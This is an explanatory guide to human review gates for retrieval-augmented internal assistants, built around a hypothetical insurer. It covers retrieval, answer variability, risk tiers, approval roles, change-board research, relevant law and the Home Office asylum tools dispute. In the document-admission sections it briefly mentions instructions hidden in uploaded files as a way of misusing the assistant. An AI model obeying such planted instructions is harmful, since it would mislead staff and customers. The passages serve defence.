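# Human review gates for the prompts, sources and answers of internal AI assistants

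## How a retrieval-augmented assistant works and what a review gate can approve

An internal AI assistant is software that answers employees' questions from their organisation's documents. For example, a call-centre agent might ask whether a policy covers a burst pipe and, seconds later, receive a paragraph in plain English with links to its source documents. Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them.

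Organisations set up review gates to keep bad answers from reaching customers. A review gate is a point at which a prompt, document, version or answer cannot go further until a named person approves it. It is not obvious what that person should approve, because an answer is produced from half a dozen parts that different people maintain, and it does not exist until somebody asks for it.

A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 call-centre staff who each ask its assistant six questions a day. If 5% of the 6,000 answers are wrong, staff get 300 wrong answers a day, which look just like the 5,700 correct ones. The average employee would get a wrong answer about every three working days.

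Both figures are guesses, but real deployments give some idea of how realistic they are. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-month pilot at the financial data company Bloomberg in which 55 employees asked about 4,000 questions. That is three or four per person per working day, so six is fairly high, as expected for people who answer phones all day. The 5% may be too low. GOV.UK Chat, a public chatbot that answers from the British government's website, works in the same way as an internal assistant. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that its accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The assessors were strict, and many of the answers they failed covered part of the question correctly. Still, a 10% error rate at the insurer would mean 600 wrong answers a day.

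### One question, followed through the system

A customer rings her insurer after coming home from six weeks away to a burst pipe. The agent types: "Customer away 6 weeks, pipe burst, is she covered?" The policy she bought in 2026 covers water damage until a home has stood empty for 60 days, so she is covered. The insurer's 2024 wording, which still applies to some earlier customers, sets the limit at 30 days.

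Before she rang, software had already split every document into passages, usually a few paragraphs long. According to *RAGExplorer* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing RAG set-ups, long passages keep more of the context, while short ones allow a more precise match. If the split falls between "we cover water damage" and the 60-day limit, the model may receive the promise without the condition. Engineers therefore often let neighbouring passages overlap, or split documents at their headings. GOV.UK Chat splits at headings. Its software cuts a searchable collection of roughly 100,000 pages into about 700,000 passages, according to *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), a public record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

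A second program, an embedding model, turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists are stored in a searchable index, which must be updated when the documents change. Software often does this unsupervised. HM Treasury's *HERMeS (HMT's Excerpt Retrieval Messaging System)*, a 2025 record of the British finance ministry's staff assistant, describes a program that monitors a shared folder and copies every change into the index. A colleague who edits a file in that folder changes the assistant's answers, perhaps without knowing it.

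When the agent submits her question, the embedding model turns it into numbers too, and the software picks the passages, perhaps five, whose numbers are closest to the question's. Some systems then re-rank these passages. GOV.UK Chat gives extra weight to more current kinds of document, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). At the insurer, the five passages might include the 60-day limit, the 30-day limit, or both.

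The software now sends the model the question, the passages and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions sent with every question. In the Bloomberg pilot, the system prompt restricted the model to the supplied documents, required citations and prescribed a fixed reply for questions the documents could not answer. DSIT's *Ask Ops Chatbot*, a 2024 record of a prototype that answers civil servants' questions about HR policy, mentions a further instruction on what to do when two policies conflict or come from different years. The insurer could use a similar instruction.

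The model then writes its answer, including the citations, which are generated like the rest of the text and can be wrong. In the Bloomberg pilot, Kabra and colleagues found links to pages that did not exist and links to real documents that did not contain the claim. An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support every claim in it, but a grounded answer can still be wrong. If the search returns only the 2024 wording, the assistant can cite the clause correctly and still wrongly tell the agent that the customer is not covered under her policy.

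### What people can change

Six parts of the system are open to change, and at a large organisation six different people may be in charge of them.

| Part | What it is | A small change at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions sent with every question | An editor removes "state the policy year", and agents can no longer tell which wording an answer rests on |
| Shared prompts | Ready-made questions or instructions that staff pick from a common library | "Is this covered?" becomes "Is this covered? Yes or no", and the 60-day condition vanishes from the answers |
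| Knowledge sources | The documents the assistant may search | A team uploads the 2024 wording without a date in its title |
| Search settings | Passage length, number of passages, search method | An engineer cuts the number of passages from seven to three, and the exclusion is no longer among them |
| Model version | The exact language model that writes the answer | A newer model treats "away" as "unoccupied", where the old one asked |
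| Filters | Checks that block a question or an answer | A rule meant for card numbers also blocks long claim numbers |

Some of the largest measured effects come from settings that a policy expert is unlikely to check. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) tested 24 versions of one assistant on the same 60 questions about a robot arm, using the same manuals and system prompt. The share of correct answers ranged from 50% to 77% depending on the search method. The larger of two models got 73% right and the smaller 62%. Supplying seven passages instead of three made no real difference. A language model marked the answers, and the figures are averages over the other settings, but these limitations are unlikely to explain a 27-point gap between search methods.

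Changes to the system prompt matter too, though not equally for every model. Hart and Weeger (2026), in *RAG-NIMBF*, compared a concise prompt with a more detailed one on 100 questions. They measured faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. The detailed prompt raised it by 10 to 13 percentage points on three models and hardly at all on another. The concise prompt also included worked examples, a requirement to answer in one sentence and instructions on when to decline, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. Still, the results suggest that approval of a prompt applies to the model it was tested on and may not carry over to another.

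The danger with documents is that the search returns the wrong ones. *Wnuan* (2026) compared three versions of a model, with and without retrieval, on questions about a company's internal knowledge. For 274 questions, none of the top five passages came from the right area of the business, and retrieval lowered scores on those questions by 4 to 21 points. When at least one passage came from the right area, the effect ranged from a 3-point loss to a 36-point gain. The mismatch may not have caused the lower scores, because harder questions may also be harder to search for.

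A filter can block an answer from appearing. GOV.UK Chat rejects any question containing text in the format of a phone number, email address or card number, and a further model call checks each draft answer before the user sees it. DSIT also lists the exact model version in use, including its date stamp, so an approver can sign off on a specific version, at least until an automatic upgrade replaces it.

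### Why approving one answer does not settle the next

Suppose a supervisor reads the burst-pipe answer, finds it correct and approves it. Later, another agent types "escape of water, unoccupied 42 days, claim ok?" A person would recognize this as the same question, but the search software may retrieve different passages because the wording is different.

Researchers at Capital One, an American bank, and the University of Maryland measured how much rewording a question changes the documents a RAG system retrieves and the answers it gives. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), they had a model reword questions from six public test sets and ran every version through a small RAG system that retrieved five documents each time. They scored the overlap between two searches as the number of documents in common divided by the number of different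 documents retrieved in all. Two searches that share three of their five documents score 3/7, or 43%. Average overlap ranged from 27% to 52%, so two rewordings of one question typically shared only two or three documents. A model judge, meaning a language model used to score another model's answers, found that the answers agreed in content 48% to 78% of the time. When the researchers supplied the same documents for every rewording, agreement rose to between 68% and 89%. Retrieval therefore explains part of the variation, and the model's own sensitivity to wording explains much of the rest.

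It is less clear whether this does harm. Average accuracy in the same study barely changed, because many of the differing answers were equally right or equally wrong. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop when people reworded the questions. On one set of multi-step questions, the most accurate of the four systems tested with embedding-based search fell from 59% correct to 43% on the human versions, and to 46% when the questions contained spelling mistakes. Those systems decided when to search, which adds a source of error that the insurer's assistant may avoid by always searching. Even so, agents typing with a customer on the line probably write more like Jang's volunteers than like a model producing neat paraphrases.

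The same question with the same passages can produce different answers. Engineers usually try to prevent this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers varied because of the load on the server. Computers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which they add up numbers. This creates tiny rounding differences, which can change the model's choice when two words are almost equally probable. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 gave the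 physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Both are true, and much of this variation is just as harmless. The amount also varies by model. At IBM, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, asked five models questions about bank filings at temperature zero, with 16 runs per condition. Two small models gave identical answers every time, two larger ones did so in 75% and 56% of runs, and the largest did so in 12.5%, or two runs. Some models ignore the temperature setting altogether, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, according to the Chinese developer's documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

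An organisation that runs its own model can eliminate this last kind of variation. Thinking Machines did so, but a job that had taken 26 seconds then took 42. The insurer would benefit only modestly, since its agents seldom type the same words twice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared the effects of repeating and rewording prompts on one older model at temperature zero. Exact repeats gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and slight rewordings did so in 57%.

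A reviewer who finds a mistake in a live answer therefore has no stored text to correct. She can only change one of the six parts and hope that the change improves other answers too. The Government Digital Service has a rule against fixes aimed at single questions in GOV.UK Chat, because every improvement has to work across the whole range of topics.

A published answer is one that somebody saves for reuse or sends outside the team, rather than one that only the person who asked will read. If the insurer stores the approved burst-pipe answer as a page that agents can open, every agent reads the same words. The page can go out of date when the policy changes, but its wording stays the same until someone edits it. If the reviewer misses a mistake, everyone who opens the page will see it until an editor corrects it, but the editor only has to do that once, in one place.

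### Four places for a gate

A gate can stand at four points, and the reviewer has different material to work with at each.

- Before a prompt or knowledge source goes live, the reviewer sees its exact text but few or none of the answers it will lead to.
- Before the organisation releases a new version of the assistant, the reviewer sees how all the parts work together on a fixed set of test questions, and nothing of the questions that are missing from the set.
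- Before anyone uses an answer, the reviewer sees the real question, the real answer and the passages behind it, for that one case.
- After use, the reviewer sees real questions and answers in bulk, along with complaints and corrections, by which time a customer may have acted on a wrong one.

Few organisations staff all four. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service concentrates on assessing releases, using automated tests and experts, and on reviewing answers after use, when live monitoring flags doubtful ones for people to check. At HM Treasury, document owners review their documents before the assistant can search them. Supervisors at the advice charity Citizens Advice approve each answer, but neither government organisation has a second person do this. HM Treasury instead requires the employee who asked the question to check the answer against its sources. This check is hardly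 a gate, because the employee can skip it and still use the answer.

The gates differ just as much in workload. An edit to the insurer's system prompt needs one approval and affects 6,000 answers a day, while a gate in front of every answer needs 6,000 approvals a day. In the burst pipe case, a reviewer of knowledge sources could notice that the 2024 wording has no date in its title. A release test would expose the problem only if it included a question about empty homes. A supervisor reading the live answer would have to know, or look up, that this customer's limit is 60 days, not 30. After the answer is used, the insurer would learn of the mistake if she complained, but a customer who believes she has no cover may never put in a claim.

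## Deciding which uses need approval and who may give it

Most of the 6,000 answers that the insurer's assistant gives each day do not need approval, and approving them all would be expensive. The insurer therefore has to decide in advance which uses of the assistant need approval, and from whom. A use is a particular group of staff asking a kind of question for a particular purpose, such as call-centre agents looking up a refund rule while a customer waits.

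### Sorting uses into three risk levels

Four questions are enough to sort most uses:

- How bad would a wrong answer be for the person it affects?
- Can the employee check the answer before acting on it?
- Does the answer reach a customer?
- If the answer is wrong, can anyone undo the harm?

Based on the replies, the insurer could assign each use one of three risk levels. A use is high risk if a wrong answer could do serious harm and either the employee cannot readily check the answer or nobody can fully undo the damage. Any other use is low risk if a wrong answer would cause inconvenience at most, or if the answer stays inside the organisation and the employee can check it. All remaining uses are medium risk.

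| Use | Effect of a wrong answer | Can the employee check? | Reaches a customer? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office opening hours | A wasted trip | Yes, on the website | Yes | Mostly | Low |
| Refund rule | A customer loses £40 | Yes, in one short clause | Yes | Yes, by paying late | Medium |
| Benefit entitlement | A family goes months without income it was due | Rarely, because several rules and personal details interact | Yes | Often not, because debts and missed deadlines remain | High |

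The burst-pipe question is high risk by this test because the repair may cost thousands of pounds and the agent cannot easily tell which year's policy applies.

The level depends on the use, not the document, so the same fact can have a higher level in one use than in another. For example, a court office's opening hours matter a great deal on the last day for lodging an appeal. The level also depends on who uses the answer, since a benefits specialist may be able to check an entitlement answer that a new call-centre agent would have to take on trust.

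The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) offers public bodies a numerical method instead. A team scores each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two scores. A drawback of multiplying is that very different risks can get the same score. A negligible error that is almost certain to happen scores 5 (5 × 1), as does a catastrophic error with a probability below 5% (1 × 5). Teams can adjust for this by weighting some risks more heavily, and the toolkit also asks organisations to state how much risk of each kind they will accept.

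Likelihood is also hard to rate for an assistant that answers thousands of questions. Suppose 5% of its answers about refunds are wrong. An error in any one answer is then "unlikely" on the toolkit's scale. But if agents ask about refunds 40 times a day, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one wrong answer in a day is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, which is "almost certain" on the same scale. The insurer should probably assume that every kind of error will happen and sort its uses by the consequences.

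Even with a list of approved uses, an agent can type a high-risk question into an assistant that the insurer approved only for low-risk ones. The simplest barrier is to leave the documents needed to answer high-risk questions out of the search index. This works only if the system prompt also instructs the model not to answer from its general knowledge, and someone tests that the instruction works.

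### A short intake form

Anyone who wants to add or change a use fills in a form. It should take no more than ten minutes, because people will look for a way around a long one. Here is the form for a new shared prompt at the insurer.

| Question | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What will change? | New shared prompt: "What refund is due if the customer cancels today?" |
| Who will use it, and when? | All 1,000 call-centre agents, during calls |
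| Which documents does it rely on, and who owns them? | 2026 cancellation terms, owned by the head of home policies |
| What is the worst plausible wrong answer? | The agent refuses a refund of about £40 that the customer is due |
| How will staff check the answer, and how long will it take? | Open the linked clause, 20 seconds |
| Will a customer hear or read it? | Yes, by phone |
| How would we discover a mistake and put it right? | Complaints and a monthly sample of calls; pay the refund late |
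| Does it use personal or confidential data? | The cancellation date, but no name or policy number |
| Who is the author, and what risk level do they propose? | Call-centre team leader; medium |

The author proposes the risk level but the approver sets it, because an author who wants a quick decision has a reason to call the use low risk. The entry on the worst plausible answer deserves the most attention. The approver needs to know who would lose what, so an entry like "The agent gets the refund wrong" would be useless.

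A new system prompt, model version or search method affects every use of the assistant, so it should need the same level of approval as the assistant's riskiest use.

### Who does what

Six roles cover most of the work. In a small organisation one person may hold several of them.

- The document owner is responsible for the content of a knowledge source. At the insurer, the head of home policies confirms that the 2026 wording is correct and that the 2024 wording carries a date.
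- The prompt author writes or edits the system prompt or a shared prompt.
- The approver decides whether a change goes live and answers for that decision afterwards.
- Compliance staff check the change against the rules of the trade, for example whether an answer about cancellation has to mention a cooling-off period.
- Data protection staff decide what personal data may enter the prompts, the index and the stored record of questions.
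- Security staff decide who can search which documents, and look for ways an outsider could misuse the assistant, such as instructions to the model hidden in an uploaded file.

The government toolkit's list also includes senior leaders, data teams, engineers and end users, and the toolkit suggests that an "AI governance officer" lead the group. All of these people may have something useful to contribute, but they should not all have to sign every form. If six people must sign and each independently has a 90% chance of replying within a week, the chance that all six reply in time is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Each signatory can also easily assume that one of the others has read the form properly. It is better to have one approver and use the answers on the form to determine which specialists to consult. The refund prompt would go to compliance, and would go to data protection only if it asked for a name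 or policy number.

### Why the author should not be the approver

Authors are bad at finding faults in their own text because they know what they meant. The team leader who wrote "if the customer cancels today" may have been thinking of new policies and not notice that an agent could use the prompt for a renewal with different terms. Authors also want their change to go through. In finance, having someone else approve the change also guards against fraud, because a person who can both write a rule and put it into effect can do so without anyone else knowing. Auditors call this separation segregation of duties.

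The second person must be able to judge the content and free to say no, so a junior colleague whose appraisal the author writes is a poor choice. Two people from the same team may share a misunderstanding, which is a reason to bring in somebody from another team for high-risk uses.

The software should block authors from approving their own changes. It should also tie each approval to the exact text the approver read. Otherwise an author who means well can get a harmless draft approved and then change it without another review.

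Separation of duties can be weaker for changes that reduce risk. One person on duty should be able to withdraw a faulty document or restore the previous approved prompt without waiting for anyone else. Introducing a new version of either would still take two people.

### A review board or delegated approvers

An organisation can send every request to a review board, a standing group that meets to decide on them. It can instead delegate the decisions to named approvers in each business area, who each decide alone as requests arrive.

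A board brings the specialists into one room and is more likely to notice that a change for the claims team will cause problems for the sales team. It also tends to be slow. Suppose the insurer's board meets twice a month and decides eight requests each time. If staff submit 30 requests a month, the backlog grows by 14 a month. After six months, 84 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than five months for a decision.

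With one extra meeting a month, the board would still decide six fewer requests than it receives. With two, it could decide 32 a month, two more than it receives, and would need seven years to clear the backlog of 168. Even without a backlog, a request waits about a week on average for the next meeting. If the request corrects a fault that produces 20 wrong answers a day, a wait of five working days results in 100 more wrong answers.

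Most requests do not need a board, so delegating them gives it more time for the rest. Suppose that 16 of the 30 requests are low risk, ten are medium and four are high. A colleague of the author reviews each low-risk change in a few minutes. Three trained approvers share the medium-risk ones, which take 45 minutes each, or two and a half hours per approver per month. The board reviews the remaining four. If its meetings last two hours, it can spend an hour on each request instead of 15 minutes.

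Delegated approvers may apply different standards, and their own managers may pressure them to approve a change. The board can limit both problems by writing down what approvers should look for and by reviewing a few of their decisions at each meeting. It should look especially at requests marked as low risk.

### What research on software changes found

Little direct evidence shows who should approve changes to AI assistants. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where companies have long used change advisory boards to approve system updates.

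DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises findings from a 2019 survey by DORA, a Google research programme on how organisations build and run software. Respondents described how their organisation approved changes and how well it delivered software. Approval by a board or a senior manager outside the team was associated with worse delivery performance, and the researchers found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

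The 2.6 figure sounds worse than it is because DORA's measures of performance include how quickly and how often a team releases changes, and a two-week approval slows a team more or less by definition. The lack of a measured benefit matters more. *Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book by researchers from the same programme, also found no correlation between external approval and the share of changes that fail, as quoted by the software vendor Kosli. But these surveys record what people say about their own organisations at one point in time. Companies with fragile systems may set up approval boards because their changes keep failing, which could hide a real benefit.

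DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier, and its data supported this. The same could easily happen at the insurer. A team that waits five months for a decision will put twelve prompt edits into one request, and if the answers then get worse, nobody will know which edit caused it.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data because it could ask the firms it regulates for their records. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) examined more than a million changes that a sample of those firms made in 2019. Review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for changes in general. The FCA questioned whether these boards provide much assurance.

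Neither number is conclusive. Major changes are harder, so they would fail more often under any system of approval, and teams may repair or drop weak proposals because they know a board will review them. Emergency changes are harder for defenders of heavy approval to explain. Firms make these quickly and with fewer checks, yet only 1.5% caused a new incident. The FCA suggests that staff may be more careful in an emergency, or that firms may not have logged a new incident when one was already open.

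The same review does not support abolishing governance. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionately fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. *The New Change Management*, by the American research company Forrester, reports that sending every change to a board had no correlation with better availability or fewer failures, while effective change management had a strong correlation with availability. The latter finding is partly circular, since one would expect "effective" management to go with good results. Together, the studies are evidence against sending everything to a board, but not against review as such.

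Regulated firms reply that they have no choice, because they must show an auditor that no one person controls a change from start to finish. ServiceNow, which sells change-management software, describes companies that keep developers and operations staff strictly apart to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting. These firms do need a second person, but not necessarily a committee. DORA argues that review by a colleague satisfies segregation of duties if the development system records who wrote the change and who approved it, and ServiceNow also disputes that every change must pass a central board. Firms at the FCA's workshops argued for boards on different grounds. They said that carefully chosen members with technical and business knowledge can find faults that one reviewer would miss, which is a reason to keep a board for the four high-risk requests.

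DORA's advice also relies on automated tests to catch what a colleague overlooks. Tests of ordinary software usually give the same result when repeated, but an assistant can pass a test question and then fail the same question in different words. Tests therefore protect the insurer less than they would a software team when a change is approved quickly. The insurer should probably classify more changes as high risk than it would based on the software research alone.

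### Laws that require approval in advance

Few laws require anyone to approve an AI assistant's answers before use. Those that do usually regulate messages to customers, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

FINRA, the private body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States, requires a licensed supervisor, called a registered principal, to approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. This requirement comes from Rule 2210 as it stood in 2025, and it has some exceptions. A retail communication is a written or electronic message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. If a brokerage's assistant drafts an explanation of fund charges for the firm's website, a principal must approve it before the firm publishes it.

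An email to one client is "correspondence" rather than a retail communication. FINRA Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise correspondence, which they can generally do with a risk-based review of a selection of messages. An answer that only an employee reads is not a retail communication either, but the firm must still supervise what the employee tells the client. The same answer can therefore need advance approval, later review or neither, depending on who receives it. This is why the intake form asks whether a customer will hear or read the answer.

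### Laws that require human oversight

Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk AI systems, a legal category much narrower than the insurer's own high-risk level. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

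This generally does not amount to approving each answer. Article 14 makes an exception for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it.

The duties are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

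Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum applications. In insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. An assistant that explains home insurance to call-centre staff would normally fall outside the list. A benefits office has to look more closely, because an assistant that finds the right paragraph of a manual may also fall outside, but one that tells a caseworker whether a particular applicant qualifies is much closer to the listed use.

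British law instead depends on how much the human contributes. Under rules rewritten by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that takes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement must tell them about it and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If a caseworker considers the evidence and reaches her own conclusion, these safeguards do not apply merely because she consulted an assistant. If she copies the assistant's conclusion into the decision letter, the organisation will struggle to argue that she was meaningfully involved.

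### Rules that require neither

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The article does not require review if the text is labelled. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

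In these guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says that material on an internal corporate network does not count as published, so the insurer could keep its burst-pipe page on its intranet without a label. A benefits agency that posted an AI-written entitlement guide on its public website would need to either label it or have it properly reviewed, because public services are a matter of public interest.

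For the Commission, a proper review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance and at least checks the facts. A spell-check, an automated review or a quick approval without real engagement does not count. The exception lapses if anyone uses AI to make a substantive change after the sign-off. These are sensible minimum standards for any approver, even at organisations with no legal duty to meet them.

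The EU's AI Act, as amended in July, also requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but does not prescribe a particular level of understanding.

Official guidance goes further than the law, but organisations outside government can ignore it. The *Generative AI Profile* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary list of suggested actions that emphasises governance, testing before release and incident reporting. The UK Government's AI Playbook (2025) tells public bodies to have a human validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. When people need a reply too quickly for anyone to review it, as with a chatbot, the playbook recommends human control at other stages, including full testing before release and regular checks afterwards. It also recommends an AI review board or programme board,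 and documented procedures for review and escalation.

### The dispute over the Home Office's asylum tools

The Playbook is guidance, but lawyers can still use it against a department that doesn't follow it. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (Open Rights Group, March 2026), a legal opinion, applied it to two tools at the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions from official notes about applicants' home countries, much as the insurer's assistant answers from policy documents. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, commissioned the opinion from three barristers, so it is a legal argument for one side. No court has endorsed it.

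The Home Office relies on the principle that a human makes every decision, but the barristers doubt that this is enough. Both tools write new text, so they can leave out an important fact before the caseworker has seen it. Open Rights Group's published summary, *Legal Opinion*, notes that 9% of the case summaries in a pilot were inaccurate and that caseworkers could not trace a summary back to the original passages. The barristers could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider the original material in full, and no adequate technical check that they did.

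From this they conclude that it is probably unlawful not to tell applicants about the tools or show them the summaries, since an applicant is well placed to correct a mistake about her own interview. They see a significant risk that a caseworker who relies on a summary will overlook relevant evidence or base a decision on a factual error, either of which could make the decision unlawful. They also warn that the department may breach its duty to make reasonable enquiries, known as the Tameside duty, if it does not properly assess the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions. EIN's news report *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* adds that they expect their findings to help applicants challenge decisions.

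The government replied mostly in written answers to MPs. The Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, said on 28 April that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim. Quality checkers ask whether the caseworker considered every document, subject experts continue to test the policy search tool, and staff can report errors to a dedicated inbox. In another answer, Norris said that caseworkers had comprehensive training on the search tool but no standard operating procedure for it. He also said that the department had completed equality and data protection assessments before the pilots. This answers part of the barristers' complaint, but not their objection that the department had not published the assessments.

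The requirement to read everything is the strongest part of this reply. If caseworkers follow it, an omission in a summary should do little harm. But reading the whole transcript takes away much of the time saved by having a summary, and the answers to Parliament contain no figures on whether caseworkers follow the rule under pressure.

The two sides disagree about what applicants should be told. Norris confirmed that the Home Office does not give applicants details of its processes or tools, and said that the use of AI had not changed this.

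The minister's answer about the Playbook was less direct. Norris said that the department follows government guidance but that the pilots predated the Playbook. In a briefing in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) treat this as confirmation that the Home Office did not follow the Playbook. That goes further than the minister's words, but they make a fair point about the dates. The Playbook appeared in February 2025, before the full rollout of the search tool in July 2025 and the summarisation tool in April 2026, so the age of the pilots does not explain what the department did at those later stages.

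In October, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that spot checks had found a higher error rate than the pilot had. It also said that neither tool's text undergoes quality assurance. These findings are compatible with the minister's account of routine quality checks, which cover interviews and decisions. A department can check its decisions regularly and still look at very few of the summaries behind them. The insurer could make the same mistake by sampling the letters it sends to customers without comparing the assistant's answers with the policy documents.

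The borders inspectorate may soon independently examine the dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it draws up next year's inspections. The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it is considering. The Home Office repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and said it would publish updated evaluations.

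## Approving the documents the assistant draws on

An assistant that searches an organisation's documents will also find outdated ones. IBM's *The hidden costs of knowledge fragmentation* reports that 65% of employees surveyed in 2026 said the guidelines for their work were outdated. IBM sells AI products and so has an interest in this finding, but even half that share would be a problem if an assistant repeated the guidelines to 1,000 people. An experienced call-centre agent knows which folders to ignore, but search software treats a forgotten draft the same as the official wording unless somebody has labelled them.

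### What to check before admitting a document

The document owner fills in the checklist below, and the approver confirms it.

| Check | What the approver confirms | A fault it prevents at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One person answers for the content | An agent reports a mistake in the storm guide, and nobody has the authority to correct it |
| Authority | This is the official rule and not a draft, a summary or somebody's notes | A trainer's slide turns "60 days" into "two months", and the assistant quotes the slide |
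| Version | The text states which policies and dates it applies to, and what it replaces | The 30-day limit from 2024 reaches a customer with a 2026 policy |
| Review date | The owner must confirm or withdraw the document by a set day | A discount that ended in March still appears in answers in November |
| Audience | The form lists the jobs, products and regions the document is for | An agent promises a payment that only claims managers can authorise |
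| Access rights | The search obeys the same limits as the original file | An agent's question brings up the fraud team's list of warning signs |
| Conflicts | Somebody has compared it with other documents on the subject | Two departments give different figures for the same charge |
| Readability after conversion | Somebody has read the text that the software extracted | A table loses its headings, and the charge for theft appears beside "water damage" |
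| Hidden or untrusted text | The extracted text matches the visible page, and its origin is known | An editor's old comment, or an outsider's instruction to the model, ends up in the index |

Software can reject a form that has no owner or review date. Conflicts and conversion take longer because somebody has to read the text.

The approver should read the converted text because the model receives that text instead of the original page. DSIT's Ask Ops prototype could extract information from tables and images, but DSIT left this feature off because it made answers slower and more expensive. If an HR policy sets out its travel allowances in a table, an approver who reads only the PDF will not notice that the assistant can't find them.

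Documents written for people often need editing before an assistant can use them well. Dzenuska and Rudzajs, in *Toward a knowledge management method for training customer support AI agents*, surveyed 20 software companies that had introduced or were introducing customer-support assistants. To fix poor answers, 90% had rewritten articles and 80% had restructured them. A language model can do some of this rewriting, but the researchers want a qualified person to check the result, especially if the original contains pictures.

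Access rights must be enforced as well as recorded on a form. The index holds a copy of every document, and if the software searches it through its own account, an employee can get answers from a file that she isn't allowed to open. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed design for governing company AI systems, recommends checking the employee's role, region and purpose at the moment of retrieval. The proposal includes no measurements, but the alternative is to give the model a confidential passage and instruct it not to reveal the contents, which works only as long as the model follows the instruction. The index must also reflect later changes in permissions. Otherwise someone who leaves the fraud team will still be able to read its documents through the assistant.

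Hidden text usually gets in by accident, as when the conversion software extracts a comment or a deleted paragraph along with the rest. But anyone who can get a document into the index can also hide instructions to the model in it, and models don't reliably distinguish such instructions from ordinary content. The insurer can limit who may add documents and keep files from outside the company in a separate collection. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page will expose hidden passages, whether accidental or deliberate.

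### How two correct documents produce a wrong answer

The customer with the burst pipe cannot stay in her flooded house in Leeds. The agent types: "Can she book a hotel, and how much do we pay?" Her 2026 policy pays up to £10,000, provided that the insurer approves the booking first. But the search returns two other documents:

- The 2024 wording pays up to £5,000 for a hotel. This is correct for customers who still have that wording.
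- A note to staff in Scotland says that customers there can book their own hotel after a flood and claim the money back. This is correct in Scotland.

The assistant answers that she can book a hotel herself and claim back up to £5,000. It correctly cites an accurate document for each claim, but both claims are wrong in her case. If she books a room tonight without approval, the insurer may refuse to pay for it.

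A reviewer has to check where, for whom and from what date a document is correct, because even an accurate document may not apply to every question. She also has to make sure that the software can use this information. If the words "Scotland only" are on the first page of a document, they won't appear with a passage from page six unless engineers attach them to every passage as a label.

Labels are useful only if the software also has the customer's region and policy year, which the agent's question doesn't include. The insurer could have the software take them from the customer's record, or instruct the assistant to ask for them.

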